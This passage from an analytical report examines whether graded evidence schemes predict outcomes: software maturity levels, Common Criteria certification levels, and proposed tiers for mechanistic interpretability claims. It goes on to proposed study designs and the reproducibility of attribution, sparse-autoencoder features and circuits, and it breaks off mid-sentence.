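Krishnan and Kellner (1999), in *Measuring process consistency*, used a finer measure than the level. They scored how consistently each of 45 projects at a leading software vendor met the CMM's goals. El Emam and Goldenson report that projects with higher scores delivered fewer defects, after allowing for product size and staff capability. This evidence is stronger than Motorola's in two respects, since it concerns defects in delivered software and takes account of skill.

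A study by McGarry and colleagues gave a weaker result. According to El Emam and Goldenson, it compared process ratings with performance in 15 projects at a single organisation. All the relationships ran in the expected direction, but none was strong evidence. With 15 projects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It isn't evidence that the levels are useless, but it doesn't independently support the larger effects found elsewhere.

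Maturity is more clearly linked to keeping to a budget. El Emam and Goldenson reanalysed 25 software projects from US Air Force contracts, all at levels 1 to 3. The median gap between budgeted and actual cost, as a share of actual cost, was 76% at level 1, 22% at level 2 and 5% at level 3. Only three of the projects were at level 1, but the trend is statistically strong (p = 0.0001), whereas the trend for schedules is weak (p about 0.10). The link with budgets makes sense because level 2 is largely about planning and tracking. A level may therefore predict the outcomes closest to its own practices better than it predicts failures.

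### Diminishing returns

In Krishnan and Kellner's data, defects fell quickly as the process score rose from a low starting point, then more slowly as it rose further. The 1998 paper on the 30 products likewise found that each initiative improved quality by less than the one before, and suggested that the first efforts may bring much of the benefit.

Motorola's figures have the same shape. Defects per million lines fell by 479 from level 2 to level 3, by 206 from 3 to 4, and by 79 from 4 to 5. But the curve would flatten even if defects halved exactly at every level, because each halving starts from a smaller number. El Emam and Goldenson give a related warning that defects can't fall below zero, so any measure of them must level off eventually, and the flattening may reflect this limit rather than a weakness in the more advanced practices.

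Whether to judge a level by its absolute or relative gains depends on what the software is for. A maker of office software may reasonably decide that removing the last 79 defects per million lines isn't worth the cost of level 5, while a maker of flight controls may decide that it is, especially if the defects that survive until then are the dangerous ones. None of these figures supports the general claim that each step on a scale adds the same amount of assurance.

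### The organisations that are missing

Most of the evidence comes from organisations that improved and kept records of it. El Emam and Goldenson point out that a company with no progress to report is unlikely to publish a case study. Published cases can therefore show that improvement is possible, but not how often it happens.

Immature organisations also tend not to count their defects. El Emam and Goldenson cite a survey in which fewer than 75 of the 300 measurement programmes started since 1980 counted as successful in 1990. Motorola's table likewise gives no defect figure for its three level 1 projects. A study that leaves out immature organisations compares only good ones with very good ones, and this narrower range makes a real relationship harder to detect. Missing data can therefore hide the benefit of maturity, while selective publication exaggerates it, and nobody knows which effect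 is larger.

Estimating missing data creates other problems. The consultant Capers Jones reported that defects fell by 90% between the bottom and the top of his own seven-level scale. When a client had no records, his firm asked the project team to reconstruct its effort from memory, and estimated defects from similar companies that did measure them. El Emam and Goldenson consider the matching defensible because the firm has a large database. But companies that measure their defects probably differ in maturity from those that don't, and maturity is the variable being tested.

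The shortage of data goes beyond the CMM. In *A Review of Methods for Evaluation of Maturity Models for Process Improvement*, Li Helgesson, Höst and Weyns searched for published evaluations of maturity models of all kinds in order to classify the evaluation methods. They noted that for most models the papers contained too little data to judge whether the model was effective.

### Skill, time and cause

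Good engineers may write better software and also make it easier for their employer to pass an assessment. If so, maturity and quality would rise together even if the formal process did not improve the software. Harter and colleagues checked for this by adding team experience and turnover to their model, and neither had a significant effect.

That check is weaker than it seems. In his dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, the CMM's lead author, Mark Paulk (2005), found that programmers' ability affected the quality of their programs but that years of experience, a common substitute for ability, did not. If the division measured experience mostly in years, adjusting for it does not account for differences in skill.

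Paulk had a better way to separate process from skill. Part of his data came from courses in which professional programmers wrote a series of programs using increasingly disciplined methods. Because the same people worked at each level of discipline, stable differences in ability can't explain the change. Quality improved by a factor of more than 2 for the best quarter of programmers and more than 4 for the worst quarter. Process discipline and individual ability both affected quality.

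Some of the improvement in the classroom may come from practice, since students wrote the later programs after working on the earlier ones. The larger gain in the bottom quarter may also be partly regression to the mean, because people who have an unlucky start tend to do better next time even if they change nothing. The exercises also tested personal habits, whereas a CMM level describes an organisation.

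The passage of time could also confound the 20-year study, because a division that builds one system for two decades gets to know the system and the customer, and its tools improve. Harter and colleagues ruled out some rival explanations, such as a change of programming language or the reuse of old code, but their model does not include time as a variable. The division's fall back to level 2 offers a small check, because the severe share was generally higher when the level was lower. But one drop in 20 years is weak evidence, and the study had no comparison division that stayed at level 1.

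El Emam and Goldenson concluded in 1999 that none of the studies they reviewed established that better processes caused better performance. The 2012 study is more careful than most of those but has the same limitation. Maturity seems to go with better software in several settings, and discipline probably causes some of the difference, but how much is unknown.

### The level or the practices within it?

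A maturity level bundles many practices, and the benefit may come from only a few of them. Diaz and Sligo attribute the improvement in quality between levels 2 and 3 to peer reviews, which they say are widely recognised as the most important single factor in detecting and preventing defects. They attribute the improvement between levels 4 and 5 to work on preventing defects and changing processes.

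If they are right about peer reviews, organisations at the first stage of Dekleva and Drehmer's order, which review code but lack formal cost estimates, should get much of the benefit of level 3 even though an assessor would rate them at level 1. The level would then predict defects only because organisations at higher levels are more likely to do reviews, and an auditor who wanted to predict defects would do better to ask about the reviews.

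Studies of ISO/IEC 15504, which rates each process separately, found similar results. In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, a more capable software design process was associated with better performance on five of the six measures, including meeting schedules and satisfying requirements. The results for smaller organisations were weak. El Emam and Goldenson add that other studies disagree about whether size matters, so it would be premature to conclude that process capability helps only large firms.

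Even "peer review" may be too broad a label. Paulk found that teams could perform reviews consistently but still faster than the recommended rate. A yes/no checklist doesn't distinguish a hurried review from a careful one, and an item such as "the developer submitted a circuit" has the same weakness.

A direct test would compare organisations that have the same useful practices but different official levels. If their defect rates were equal, knowing the level wouldn't help predict defects once the practices were known. The 20-year study can't make this comparison because it gives each product a single maturity score, and many practices changed together as the division moved up.

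### Grading the scrutiny of a product

A CMM level describes the organisation that makes the software, whereas interpretability evidence describes a particular model. Excellent and disorganised organisations can both release good or bad products. The most relevant precedent is therefore a scheme that grades how closely someone has examined a product.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology, is such a scheme. According to *SoK* (2026), an accredited laboratory evaluates a product against defined security requirements, a national body reviews the laboratory's work, and more than 30 countries recognise the resulting certificate. Evaluations have seven assurance levels, from EAL 1, the least rigorous, to EAL 7. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) describes each level as a package of requirements that covers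 the whole development process with a given strictness. The scheme thus certifies the product but also examines the vendor's methods.

A higher level means closer scrutiny, not stronger protection. Two firewalls can have identical security features but different levels because one vendor paid for a deeper evaluation. The levels are a good parallel to the claimed order because a developer also moves up that order by producing a deeper kind of evidence about the same model.

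Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, tested whether higher levels go with fewer security flaws. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the product names with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. When they checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct. The software linked 362 products to at least one known vulnerability. For the comparison with assurance levels, they counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the product's certificate was valid.

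The level had practically no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.02, with a p-value of 0.16. Products at higher levels did have less severe vulnerabilities on average, with a correlation of −0.28. Janovsky and colleagues also examined the separate requirements from which the levels are built:

| Level or requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
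|---|---|---|
| Assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

They call the relationships with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks, and the correlation for the EAL accounts for about 8%. The severity results also rest on a much smaller sample, about 200 products judging by the reported p-values, because only products with a known vulnerability have an average severity. As in the 20-year study, the clearest result is about the severity of known problems rather than their number.

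Several individual requirements did slightly better than the overall level on both outcomes. The differences are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with the suspicion that a few practices account for most of any benefit. A vendor who sought a high level for its own sake would spend money on requirements with no visible link to vulnerabilities.

By contrast, products with stricter requirements for flaw remediation, meaning procedures for receiving and fixing reports of flaws, had slightly more known vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues write that they found no positive associations, but they tested only for negative ones. Their p-value of 0.994 for the number of vulnerabilities corresponds to 0.006 in a test for a positive association. The procedures are unlikely to create flaws. A vendor that invites reports and publishes fixes gives the database more to record, so counting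 known failures can penalise vendors that look for them.

### What a product certificate can miss

The database is also uneven because researchers and attackers spend more time on widely used software. An operating system could therefore have far more known vulnerabilities than an obscure device at the same level and still be safer. A simple correlation does not account for a product's type or popularity.

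Although there are seven levels, most certified products are at EAL4+, which is level 4 with some additional requirements. This concentration also makes it harder to detect a difference between levels.

A more serious gap is that Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of the main analysis, because the industry rarely reports its flaws to the database. Only two distinct vulnerabilities matched certified smartcards, but they affected 23 certificates. One of them, ROCA, was a flaw in how chips generated encryption keys, which let attackers recover private keys. It affected Estonian identity cards, among other products. The correlations therefore exclude a category where high assurance levels are common and some of the best-known failures occurred.

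ROCA also shows how many evaluations can miss the same flaw. The flaw was in a software library that several certified chips shared. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to it and found another 119 that referred to those 16. The products' separate certificates weren't independent evidence that the shared library was sound.

A vendor can also keep a weakness outside the evaluation, because the certificate covers only a defined part of the product under stated assumptions. One network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers couldn't connect a malicious device to its local network, so the evaluators probably never tested its network interface. An EAL4 certificate for Windows likewise assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. Both certificates were accurate, but a buyer who saw only the level could easily expect protection that nobody had examined. Janovsky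 and colleagues count vulnerabilities anywhere in the product, because most buyers would expect the certificate to cover all of it, so some of the vulnerabilities they count are in parts the laboratory was never asked to check.

*SoK* examines the evaluations to explain such failures, and sorts the failures into nine classes by the stage of the evaluation and the evaluator's task. In one example, attackers defeated a certified device for entering bank PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. The level of an evaluation can't reveal this kind of oversight, because it records the work the evaluators had to do, not whether they thought of the right attack.

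A certificate also applies to a fixed configuration at one point in time. *SoK* warns that cloud services, continuous updates and AI components strain this arrangement. If a developer retrains a model after an audit, the auditor's circuit diagram describes a version that customers no longer use.

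## Coding published interpretability claims as scale data

Researchers could test software maturity levels because assessors had recorded which practices each organisation followed. Interpretability has no comparable records. Nobody appears to have published a Guttman, Mokken or Rasch analysis of interpretability evidence, although one could exist under another name. The closest available sources are two proposals for grading claims about what happens inside a model. One includes 13 worked examples, enough to try such an analysis.

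### Two ways to grade a claim

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework last updated in May 2026, grades how well the evidence supports a claim such as "these attention heads choose the right name". Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five tiers, each with a minimum package of evidence:

| Tier | Name | Main requirements added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposed | A defined claim, a testable prediction and at least one measurement |
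| 2 | Causally suggestive | Necessity, with an effect large enough to matter |
| 3 | Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency, specificity, consistency and reliable measurement |
| 4 | Triangulated | Agreement between methods that rest on different assumptions |
| 5 | Validated (within scope) | A known function for every component and a confirmed new prediction |

Necessity means that switching the parts off changes the behaviour more than switching off the same number of random parts does. Sufficiency means that the parts still produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is off. Specificity means that switching the parts off harms this behaviour much more than it harms unrelated ones.

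The tiers are cumulative by definition. Each package includes the packages below it, a claim must meet every requirement in full to move up, and the claim's weakest area sets its tier. A claim supported by several independent methods but never tested by intervention would stay at tier 1. Like the CMM's levels, the tiers therefore hide any Guttman errors. Two verdicts, "underdetermined" and "disconfirmed", are not part of the order.

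Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rules out a single summary score, because two circuits with the same score can have very different strengths and weaknesses. On a perfect cumulative scale, the total would determine which items a claim had passed, so this couldn't happen. The framework's design therefore doesn't seem to assume that the evidence itself is cumulative, even though its tiers are.

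*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* takes a looser approach, matching common mistakes with checks: an analyst who uses a probe should follow it with an intervention, and one who copies activations between prompts should try several sets of prompts. These checks do not form a sequence, since an analyst can do the second without training a probe. Letter grades based on them would form a cumulative scale only if each grade also required the checks for every lower grade. The paper says such guidelines should set minimal requirements and serve as "guides, not doctrines", and it warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. It also says nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

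Both proposals cite GRADE, a system that doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence. Neither includes data showing that evidence for a claim accumulates in a fixed order.

### Thirteen claims and one Guttman error

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* applies the framework to 13 published claims, and most of the individual studies give a verdict on each criterion. In the table below, 1 means a pass, including a qualified pass, and 0 means any lesser verdict. The codes for the docstring and gender bias circuits come from summary verdicts.

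| Claim | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition: a toy network adds numbers using sine and cosine waves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Superposition: toy networks store more features than they have dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Induction heads: a pair of attention heads continues repeated sequences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| IOI circuit: 26 heads complete a sentence with the right name | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
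| Knowledge neurons: particular layers store facts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Copy suppression: heads stop the model from wrongly repeating a word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Greater-Than circuit: heads choose a later year | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Successor heads: heads find the next item in a series | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Docstring circuit: heads track variable names in code documentation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Othello: a network keeps track of the board in a game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
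| SAE features in general | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probes in general | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gender bias circuits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Passes** | **9** | **5** | **4** | |

Copy suppression produces the only Guttman error, because it passes specificity, the hardest item in this sample, but fails sufficiency. Unrelated items with the same totals would produce 5.2 errors on average, so H = 1 − 1/5.2 = 0.81, which is a strong scale by Mokken's rules of thumb. The error doesn't contradict the official tiers, which put both sufficiency and specificity at tier 3.

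This result is only an illustration, and there are good reasons to distrust it. The claims in the sample were chosen to show the framework's full range of verdicts, from fully understood toy models to methods that involve no intervention. A wide spread raises H, as Roskam and colleagues pointed out. If we remove the three claims that pass everything and the four that pass nothing, the remaining six still contain one error, but only 0.67 errors are now expected by chance, so H falls to −0.50. Removing claims by their scores is no fairer than including so many extreme ones, but it shows that the extremes produce the high value.

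The graders also knew the expected order, as in the SPICE trials. An order that starts with necessity may reflect convenience, because switching off a part and seeing what breaks is usually the easiest of the three experiments, so researchers tend to do it first.

The framework's ratings don't always follow its own order. Tier 3 requires calibration, which means comparing the main result with a published reference point. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of induction heads rates calibration as only partial but places the claim at tier 4. This is a Guttman error in the official order, and the tier alone doesn't show it. Under the framework, nobody can judge whether the story about a mechanism fits the evidence until the mechanism is real, generalisable, coherent and well measured. Yet for the IOI circuit, copy suppression, the Greater-Than circuit and successor heads, the case studies rate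 the story as strong but generalisation and control as weak or partial.

### Where two coders would disagree

The IOI circuit could be coded 110, 100 or 111. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* reports that the 26 heads alone recover 87% of the model's preference for the right name when analysts replace every other component's activations with their averages. With other ways of switching components off, the figure falls below 50%. The case study passes the circuit on sufficiency with a note about the method, which gives 110. But the overview of all 13 cases lists only induction heads and modular addition as having full or path-level sufficiency, so a coder who followed it would write 100. Specificity is also uncertain, because the case study calls it untested, whereas an example in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* gives three of the same heads a specificity score of 14.2, above the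 threshold of 10. The example may only illustrate the format of a verdict, but a coder who took it at face value would write 111.

The mark for copy suppression depends on what counts as sufficiency. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* gives it a partial mark because nobody has tested whether the heads can prevent copying on their own. However, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) explains 76.9% of the effect of one such head. A coder who accepted this measure and set the threshold at 75% would mark the claim as passing, which would remove the table's only Guttman error.

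A zero also doesn't show whether a claim was tested. The IOI circuit has a zero for specificity because its discoverers didn't test for it, whereas knowledge neurons have one because the tests went badly. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of knowledge neurons explains that editing the layer that supposedly stores "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can also corrupt related facts. Coders should record untested and failed claims separately, because the difference matters a lot to an auditor.

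A claim can also be hard to code when it is unclear which models it covers. Superposition passes every test in toy models, but according to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, researchers have inferred the same facts in real models without demonstrating them. One coder could therefore write 111 and another 000, even if they agree about every experiment.

Graders can disagree even about the best-supported claims. Induction heads are the framework's strongest result in a real language model, but they pass only two of the three statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). The framework's own grades are also inconsistent. Its main page on verdicts lists copy suppression and the Greater-Than circuit as typical of tier 3, while its case studies place both at tier 2.

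### The same claims by kind of evidence

Necessity, sufficiency and specificity measure how well someone has tested a claim, but the claimed order ranks kinds of evidence, so testing it requires different codes. Seven of the published claims are specific enough to code this way. Attribution here means scores for how much individual parts of the model contribute, including scores from switching them off one at a time. Logging is excluded because every study had to run the model and could have recorded the results.

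| Claims | Attribution | Features | Circuit | Guttman errors per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Greater-Than, docstring, induction heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Othello | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Modular addition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the seven claims don't fit the proposed order. Four have a circuit without features, and the Othello study has features without attribution scores, because it used a probe and then changed the activations along the direction the probe had found. The five errors are slightly more than the 4.6 expected by chance, so H is about −0.09 and these studies show no sign of a cumulative scale.

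Seven studies are too few to settle the matter, and the codes are debatable. For example, modular addition is marked for attribution because the researchers removed one wave frequency at a time and saw which sums went wrong, which a stricter coder might not count. The IOI study dates from 2022, about two years before SAEs worked on large models, so it could hardly have included SAE features. More basically, a research paper needs only one convincing line of evidence, whereas a developer's assurance file could contain several. A developer that produces circuits might also have features for the same model, published elsewhere or not at all.

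### What a proper study would need

The study should use a model release as its unit, meaning one version that a developer makes available on a particular date. Individual claims are easier to find and would be enough for studying which kinds of evidence occur together, but they can't be matched to failures, which happen to deployed systems. There are no incident records, for example, for the claim that certain heads in GPT-2 Small prefer later years. The evidence for each release would need to be about the same behaviour, such as refusing to help with weapons. Otherwise a developer could appear to have a complete set by combining features for one behaviour with a circuit for another.

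Each item needs a test that a coder can apply without knowing what the other items show:

- **Logging:** an outside reviewer can retrieve complete records for a random sample of requests.
- **Attribution:** the scores predict which parts matter on new prompts better than a random ranking does.
- **Features:** removing the feature changes the named behaviour more than removing a random direction of the same size.
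- **Circuit:** switching the parts off does more harm than switching off a random set of the same size, and the parts alone reproduce the behaviour under two methods of switching off the rest.

The test for features matters because many published features would probably fail it. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, describes current practice as "largely correlational and ad hoc". Khera instead proposes comparing runs of the model with and without the feature, using a test that researchers can stop at any point without increasing the rate of false positives. Coders should mark a feature present only if the file documents it separately, so that the coding rule doesn't create the expected order.

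Two coders should work independently from the same files, without knowing the claimed order of the items or whether the release later failed. They should mark each item as passed, failed, not attempted or not disclosed. Researchers should report Cohen's kappa for every item before the coders discuss their differences, and run the analysis separately on each coder's original marks. If the two sets of marks lead to different conclusions, the items aren't reliable enough to support a conclusion.

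Researchers must also set the rule for rejecting the order in advance. Mechanistic Validity reports no known circuit paper that stated beforehand a numerical result that would refute its claim. Researchers could reasonably fix the order as logging, attribution, features, and circuits, then calculate H with a 95% interval. They would reject the order as a cumulative scale if the whole interval lay below 0.30. They would accept it only if the whole interval lay above 0.30, every pair of items had a positive H, and no two items switched order between groups of developers. Any other result would leave the question open.

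This rule requires a large sample. If the true pattern resembles the 20 invented files from earlier, with an H of 0.19, a study of 340 releases would reject the order only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 550 releases, and more in practice because versions from the same developer share staff and methods.

Testing whether higher kinds of evidence go with fewer failures needs a separate decision rule and even more data. If one release in five has a circuit, and the serious failure rate is 20% for those releases and 30% for the rest, a study needs about 940 releases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting the failures in each release, instead of recording only whether there were any, would reduce this number. Researchers could reject the claim about failures if the interval for the effect of each step excluded any reduction larger than 10%.

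Failure should be defined with a time limit, for example as any confirmed serious incident involving the behaviour in the file in the twelve months after release. The people who search for incidents shouldn't know what evidence the developer had. They should also run the same tests on every release, since popular models attract more people looking for faults, much as popular products do in the vulnerability database. Only evidence from before the release should count. Developers often investigate a model because it has failed, and if circuits found in those investigations were included in the data, they would seem to predict the failures that led to their discovery.

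### The most studied models are also the most exposed

Even with these precautions, differences in capability between models could reverse the result. Researchers put most of their effort into the most capable models. Those models also have the most users, get the hardest tasks and attract the most attackers, so they have more opportunities to fail.

In the invented example below, half of 200 releases are highly capable. Releases with circuits fail less often in both groups, but more often overall:

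| Releases | With circuits: failed / total | Without circuits: failed / total |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable | 24 / 80 (30%) | 8 / 20 (40%) |
| Less capable | 1 / 20 (5%) | 8 / 80 (10%) |
| **All** | **25 / 100 (25%)** | **16 / 100 (16%)** |

Circuit evidence looks harmful in the overall comparison because most releases that have it are highly capable. Researchers should therefore compare releases of similar capability and measure failures relative to use, such as incidents per million requests. But capability is hard to measure, and a million requests for recipes carry far less risk than a million requests to run commands on a company's servers. Developers may also choose to study the models that worry them most, for reasons that benchmarks don't capture, and researchers can't adjust for differences that nobody has measured.

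A public testing body with more models than analysts could draw lots to decide which ones get a circuit study before release, while giving all of them the same ordinary tests. Random assignment would make capability and developers' private worries unrelated to the circuit study, apart from chance. With equal groups, detecting the same fall from 30% to 20% would take about 590 releases. That is still far more than one testing body is likely to study in a year, so several would have to pool their results.

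## Would two analysts produce the same evidence?

The two coders in that study would read the same file. An auditor also needs to know whether a second analyst, working on the same model, would have produced the same file. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare the results directly.

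Evidence that changes with the analyst can't support a higher grade. Suppose many competent analysts study the same model and each makes one statement about it, and no two different statements can both be true. The share of analysts who are right then can't exceed the share who made the most common statement. If 40% made the most common statement, a statement picked at random from all the analysts' has at most a 40% chance of being true, however detailed it is.

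Analysts can agree and still learn nothing about the model. A method that highlighted "nerve agent" in every network, including one with random weights, would give them all the same heat map. Good evidence should vary with the model but not with the analyst. Researchers have tested attribution, features and circuits for both properties, though rarely with the same measures.

### Logging as the baseline

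An operational log takes little judgement to produce because the system writes it, and two analysts who open the same log read the same words. If they rerun the model instead, they may get different replies, because chat models usually pick their words partly at random. Each run still has its own correct record. Activation logs should match, apart from rounding, if both analysts use the same weights, prompt and software.

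The reviewers still have to use judgement when they classify what they read. One may count a reply that gives half the recipe and a warning as a refusal, and the other may not. Software assessors who rated the same documents also agreed fairly well but far from perfectly. Nobody seems to have measured how well analysts agree about AI logs, so the case for logging as the most repeatable kind of evidence is based on how logs are made rather than on measured agreement.

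### Attribution depends on the method and the question

Gradient attribution is arithmetic, so two analysts who apply the same formula to the same prompt and output get the same scores. Their scores can differ when they choose different formulas, and some formulas turned out to give scores that depend very little on the model.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the best-known test of whether heat maps of images depend on the model they are meant to explain. For a simple model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. To check whether the same holds in a deep network, the test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compares the heat maps before and after. A companion test retrains the model on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based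 Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in reply that the outcome of the checks depends on the images. It used tasks in which each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed on these tasks. This supports using Guided Backpropagation on some data, but it also means that an analyst can't cite a pass on one dataset as proof that the method works on another.

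Methods that pass can still contradict each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed that people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the measurements as median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means two methods rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

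That paper also gives the best defence of attribution. Two methods may compare the input with different baselines, or alter it in different ways. They then compute different quantities, so it would be strange if their results agreed. Disagreement counts against a method only when both were meant to compute the same quantity.

The question is harder to define for language models, because each new word of a reply depends on both the prompt and the words the model has already written. When a model has written "I can't", much of the score for the next word may fall on those words and little on "nerve agent" in the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls it a fallacy to read such scores as an answer about the prompt, and argues that analysts should judge each method together with a stated question and set-up. Some variation may remain even then. *Explanation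 Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on two language classifiers and argues that a method's bias toward certain words or positions can depend on the type of model and the random seed.

Closely related methods agree more. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested attribution on 60 language model failures by altering the highest-scoring tokens. Two methods from one family led to a fix in every case, after altering an average of 1.7 and 2.0 tokens, while a plain gradient method sometimes failed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods for a different task, scoring the training examples behind an output, and found high agreement within families but not between them. Two analysts who agree only to use attribution therefore have little reason to expect matching results.

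### Features depend on the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts from. Two analysts who train their own SAEs will normally use different seeds. If they download the same published SAE, they will have identical features, but only because they are relying on one piece of work.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize average similarity, once using the weights that detect features and once using the weights that write them back. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia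 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. Likewise, an analyst who reports a feature for "request for dangerous chemistry" could be right about what activates it, and a colleague who trains an SAE with another seed might still find no such feature.

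Later work is more favourable for some designs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all the other runs or almost none. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones.

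The unstable features also covered much the same region of the activations each time, but their individual directions differed, so a feature found once might have no exact match the next time. An auditor could reasonably rely on a finding about the region, but not on the label of a single unstable feature.

Agreement depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied k, the number of features that may be active at once. After a billion tokens of training, about 64% of features were stable across seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and almost none at k = 256. An analyst can spot the doubtful features without training many SAEs, since six statistics from a single run separated stable from unstable features with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance.

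### Good scores on random networks

The other test is whether features get worse when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had randomised. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then tried to use it to tell correctly marked examples of the feature from incorrectly marked ones. A feature scores as interpretable if its description helps with this task.

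In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was narrower in the largest models than in the smallest, which makes the result more worrying for audits of large models. Heap and colleagues included a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. It scored near chance, so not everything passes the test.

A plausible explanation is that a random network preserves structure already present in the text. A feature that responds only to the word "nerve" is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about nerve agents. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models than in random ones, where they still responded to only one word or a few. A measure of how many different words activate each feature showed this difference, but the automatic score did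 not.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Across several designs, the partly randomised SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. The editing result is the most surprising, because a test that involves an intervention should be harder to pass by luck.

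They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. An auditor therefore can't use common scores to decide which of two conflicting feature catalogues to believe, since both may score well and still be mostly wrong.

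Probes have a milder form of the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained one on a language model with random weights, and it predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of one trained on a random network takes very little work, and it removes some of these false findings and shrinks others.

### Circuits depend on how analysts test and find them

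Analysts usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they switch off everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that this score depends on how the analyst switches off the rest of the model. The analyst can target whole components or single connections, replace their values with an average or with values from another prompt, and do this at every token or only at some. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

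The IOI circuit, which picks the right name to complete a sentence, originally scored 87%. When it was retested with other reasonable choices of method, its scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit rates the wrong name as more likely, to above 100%, where it favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit could have a good average and still do badly on many sentences.

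As with attribution, some of this variation arises because analysts ask different questions. Miller and colleagues explain that setting the removed parts to zero tests whether the circuit includes the machinery for deciding that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences assumes that decision has been made and tests only the choice of name. Both tests are legitimate, but a score of "87% faithful" is close to meaningless in a file unless the analyst also records which test was used.

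The circuit itself can change as well as its score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits 100 times on random resamples of the same prompts, using three models and three tasks. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

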